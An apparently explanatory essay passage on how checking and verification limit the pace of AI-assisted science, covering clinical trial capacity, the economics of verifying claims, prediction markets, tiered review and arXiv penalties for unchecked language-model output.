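DeBardeleben gives an example of how fast research can move when checking takes almost no effort. The degree–diameter problem asks for the largest network in which each point has a limited number of links and can reach any other point in a limited number of steps. A computer can check a proposed network exactly. A public table tracks the records for 126 versions of the problem, and its log lists 192 new records this year up to 7 October, across 80 of the versions. DeBardeleben cautions that the older logs are incomplete and that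 the burst of records doesn't prove AI was the cause.

In chemistry, the A-Lab's robots finished their work in 17 days, but the argument over what they had made lasted far longer. Faster synthesis had shifted the bottleneck to identifying the powders.

Clinical trials are the clearest example of a bottleneck, and they were one long before AI agents. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market. Such costs have roughly doubled every nine years after inflation, despite better software for drug design. If a disease has 10,000 willing volunteers and each trial needs 500, doctors can run 20 trials, whether AI agents propose 30 treatments or 30,000. Treatments tailored to particular patients make this harder. If the volunteers were divided into ten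 types of 1,000 each, there would be enough of each type for only two trials.

Checks can also become much cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. Crop trials have less room to improve, because a test of drought resistance takes at least one growing season.

Some of the work of checking is avoidable in any field, because it consists of reconstructing material that developers didn't release. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, mostly in computing. The developers of 20 had released their code, but only nine had released the execution logs or random seeds (the starting values for a program's random choices) that others would need to reproduce a run.

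### Why checking might not set the pace

If AI agents can do most scientific reasoning, they should be able to do most of the checking too, since checking is largely reading, calculating and looking for mistakes. Coding agents have already reproduced most of the published results in some tests, and Lean can check a proof of any length. Developers can also scale up the number of checking agents as easily as the number of agents doing research.

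Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, doubts that better AI will be enough for checking to keep up. He argues that a better generator produces many more papers, while a better checker must still examine them one at a time. This is unconvincing, because generators also write papers one at a time and both can run in parallel. His stronger reason is that, however good the best systems become, fraudulent or careless authors can use worse ones and benefit from any paper that looks plausible enough to pass. Journals would therefore have to run good checkers on every paper.

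DeBardeleben accepts that agents will make checking easier, but replies that reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. That is convincing for drugs and materials, though it hardly applies to mathematics or algorithms, where the decisive check is itself a computation.

Laboratories can also add capacity by using robots or paying outside companies to run standard experiments. How much this helps depends on the step with the least capacity. DeBardeleben imagines agents proposing 10,000 compositions for a material that must survive extreme conditions. Simulations cut the list to 40, the programme makes six, and only two fit into the schedule of the instrument that tests them. Ten times as many simulations or furnaces would still leave two tests, but a second instrument could double that number. Tomašev and colleagues expect robots to help most where an experiment can become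 a standard service. They also warn that agents may need strict limits on work with explosive or toxic materials.

Perhaps most claims don't need checking at all. Suppose a claim is true with probability $p$, acting on it would waste $L$ dollars if it were false, and a conclusive check costs $c$. For someone who would otherwise act on the claim, the check pays only if

$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true and checking it costs $5,000. A programmer who could try the claimed method in $2,000 worth of time should skip the check, because it would save only $800 on average. A company about to spend $500,000 based on the claim should pay for the check, which would save $200,000 on average. Many claims never lead to either kind of decision.

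But checking becomes more worthwhile when many people use the same claim. If 100 laboratories each spent $2,000 trying the method, together they would waste $80,000 on average, far more than the $5,000 check. No single laboratory would gain by paying for the check, because each would waste only $800 on average. Unchecked claims can therefore do harm even when each user acts sensibly.

In an essay on whether AI could slow science, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the limit is researchers' attention. They note that the number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while measures of progress stayed level or declined. Researchers can read only so many papers, so as the number grows, they focus on work that is already famous, and authors with unusual ideas struggle to find readers. Checking would not solve this, because even a correct paper has no effect if nobody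 reads it.

They also argue that progress depends on better theories. Before plate tectonics, geologists thought mountains formed because the Earth was cooling, and more findings within that framework, however well checked, would not have replaced it. AI models that predict well without explaining anything could lead scientists to keep using a bad theory for longer.

Their evidence has weaknesses, partly because progress is hard to measure. One of their citation measures doesn't count AlphaFold as a breakthrough, as they acknowledge. They were also writing about the AI of 2025, and agents that read the whole literature might find papers that people neglect. Still, their argument fits mathematics better than the bottleneck argument does. Even when OpenAI's October manuscripts came with formal proofs, mathematicians had to work out which results mattered and how they related to earlier work.

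### Choosing what to check

An institute with more claims than it can check needs a way to choose which ones to check. *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining statistical thresholds, a search for anomalies and prediction markets. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if a claim passes an independent check, so a price of 50 cents means that traders think the claim has about a 50% chance of passing. If acting on a false claim would waste $100,000, checking a claim priced at 50 cents would save $50,000 on average, and checking one priced at 95 cents would save $5,000.

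A prediction market still depends on checking, because a contract on a claim that nobody tests never pays out. The organisers could pick some claims to check at random, so that every claim had a chance of being tested, and refund the contracts on the rest. Authors might buy contracts on their own claims to make those claims look more credible, and if most traders were AI agents with the same training, the price would mainly reflect their shared opinion.

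Mo suggests three levels of review. Software checks every claim for consistency and basic statistical errors, people inspect a random sample plus anything the software flags, and experts fully review the claims with the highest stakes. The random sample turns up fewer true claims, but it is worth including because without it the imaginary institute could not tell whether its ranking worked. If the institute used 30 of its 100 checks on random claims and three passed, it could estimate that between 2% and 27% of all its claims were true.

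Tomašev and colleagues recommend spending in stages, first on calculations, then on small experiments and only then on full-scale ones, and revising the plan as results arrive. CACHE's rounds of retesting worked similarly. But a cheap first test may reject a good idea, and nobody will find out unless the organisers send a few of the rejected ideas forward.

DeBardeleben describes another weakness of ranking claims one by one, which is that every project on the list can look promising while all of them depend on the same wrong assumption. He would reserve some laboratory time for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the whole programme.

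Claims that miss out on full checking still need a status. *The Verification Bottleneck* would give each claim a status based on how thoroughly anyone has checked it, with stated conditions for moving up or down. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) would publish each claim with an explicit statement of what is not being claimed. Co-Scientist's leukaemia result might read: "KIRA6 stopped one leukaemia cell line at a low concentration; this does not show that a safe dose would help patients." A label like this takes almost no effort to write, but like a stated context of use, it has to stay attached to the claim.

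The institute in the example would label 900 claims a month as provisional, so most of the claims in its library would soon be unchecked. Another approach is to make producing a claim take more effort. *Flooded Zones Part 1* borrows a rule from computer networks, under which anyone who requests a service must put in more effort than the provider does. For a journal, that could mean requiring authors to submit working code, complete logs and the result of an automated audit before an editor reads the paper. Honest researchers with little money would find this harder than a company that runs thousands of agents, unless the journal supplied the tools.

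Publishers can also punish carelessness. arXiv now bans authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence that they didn't check what a language model wrote, such as references to papers that don't exist. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept each of their new papers before they can post it on arXiv. The rule covers only carelessness that leaves obvious traces, so it wouldn't apply to an author who unknowingly reused the leaked civil-war data.
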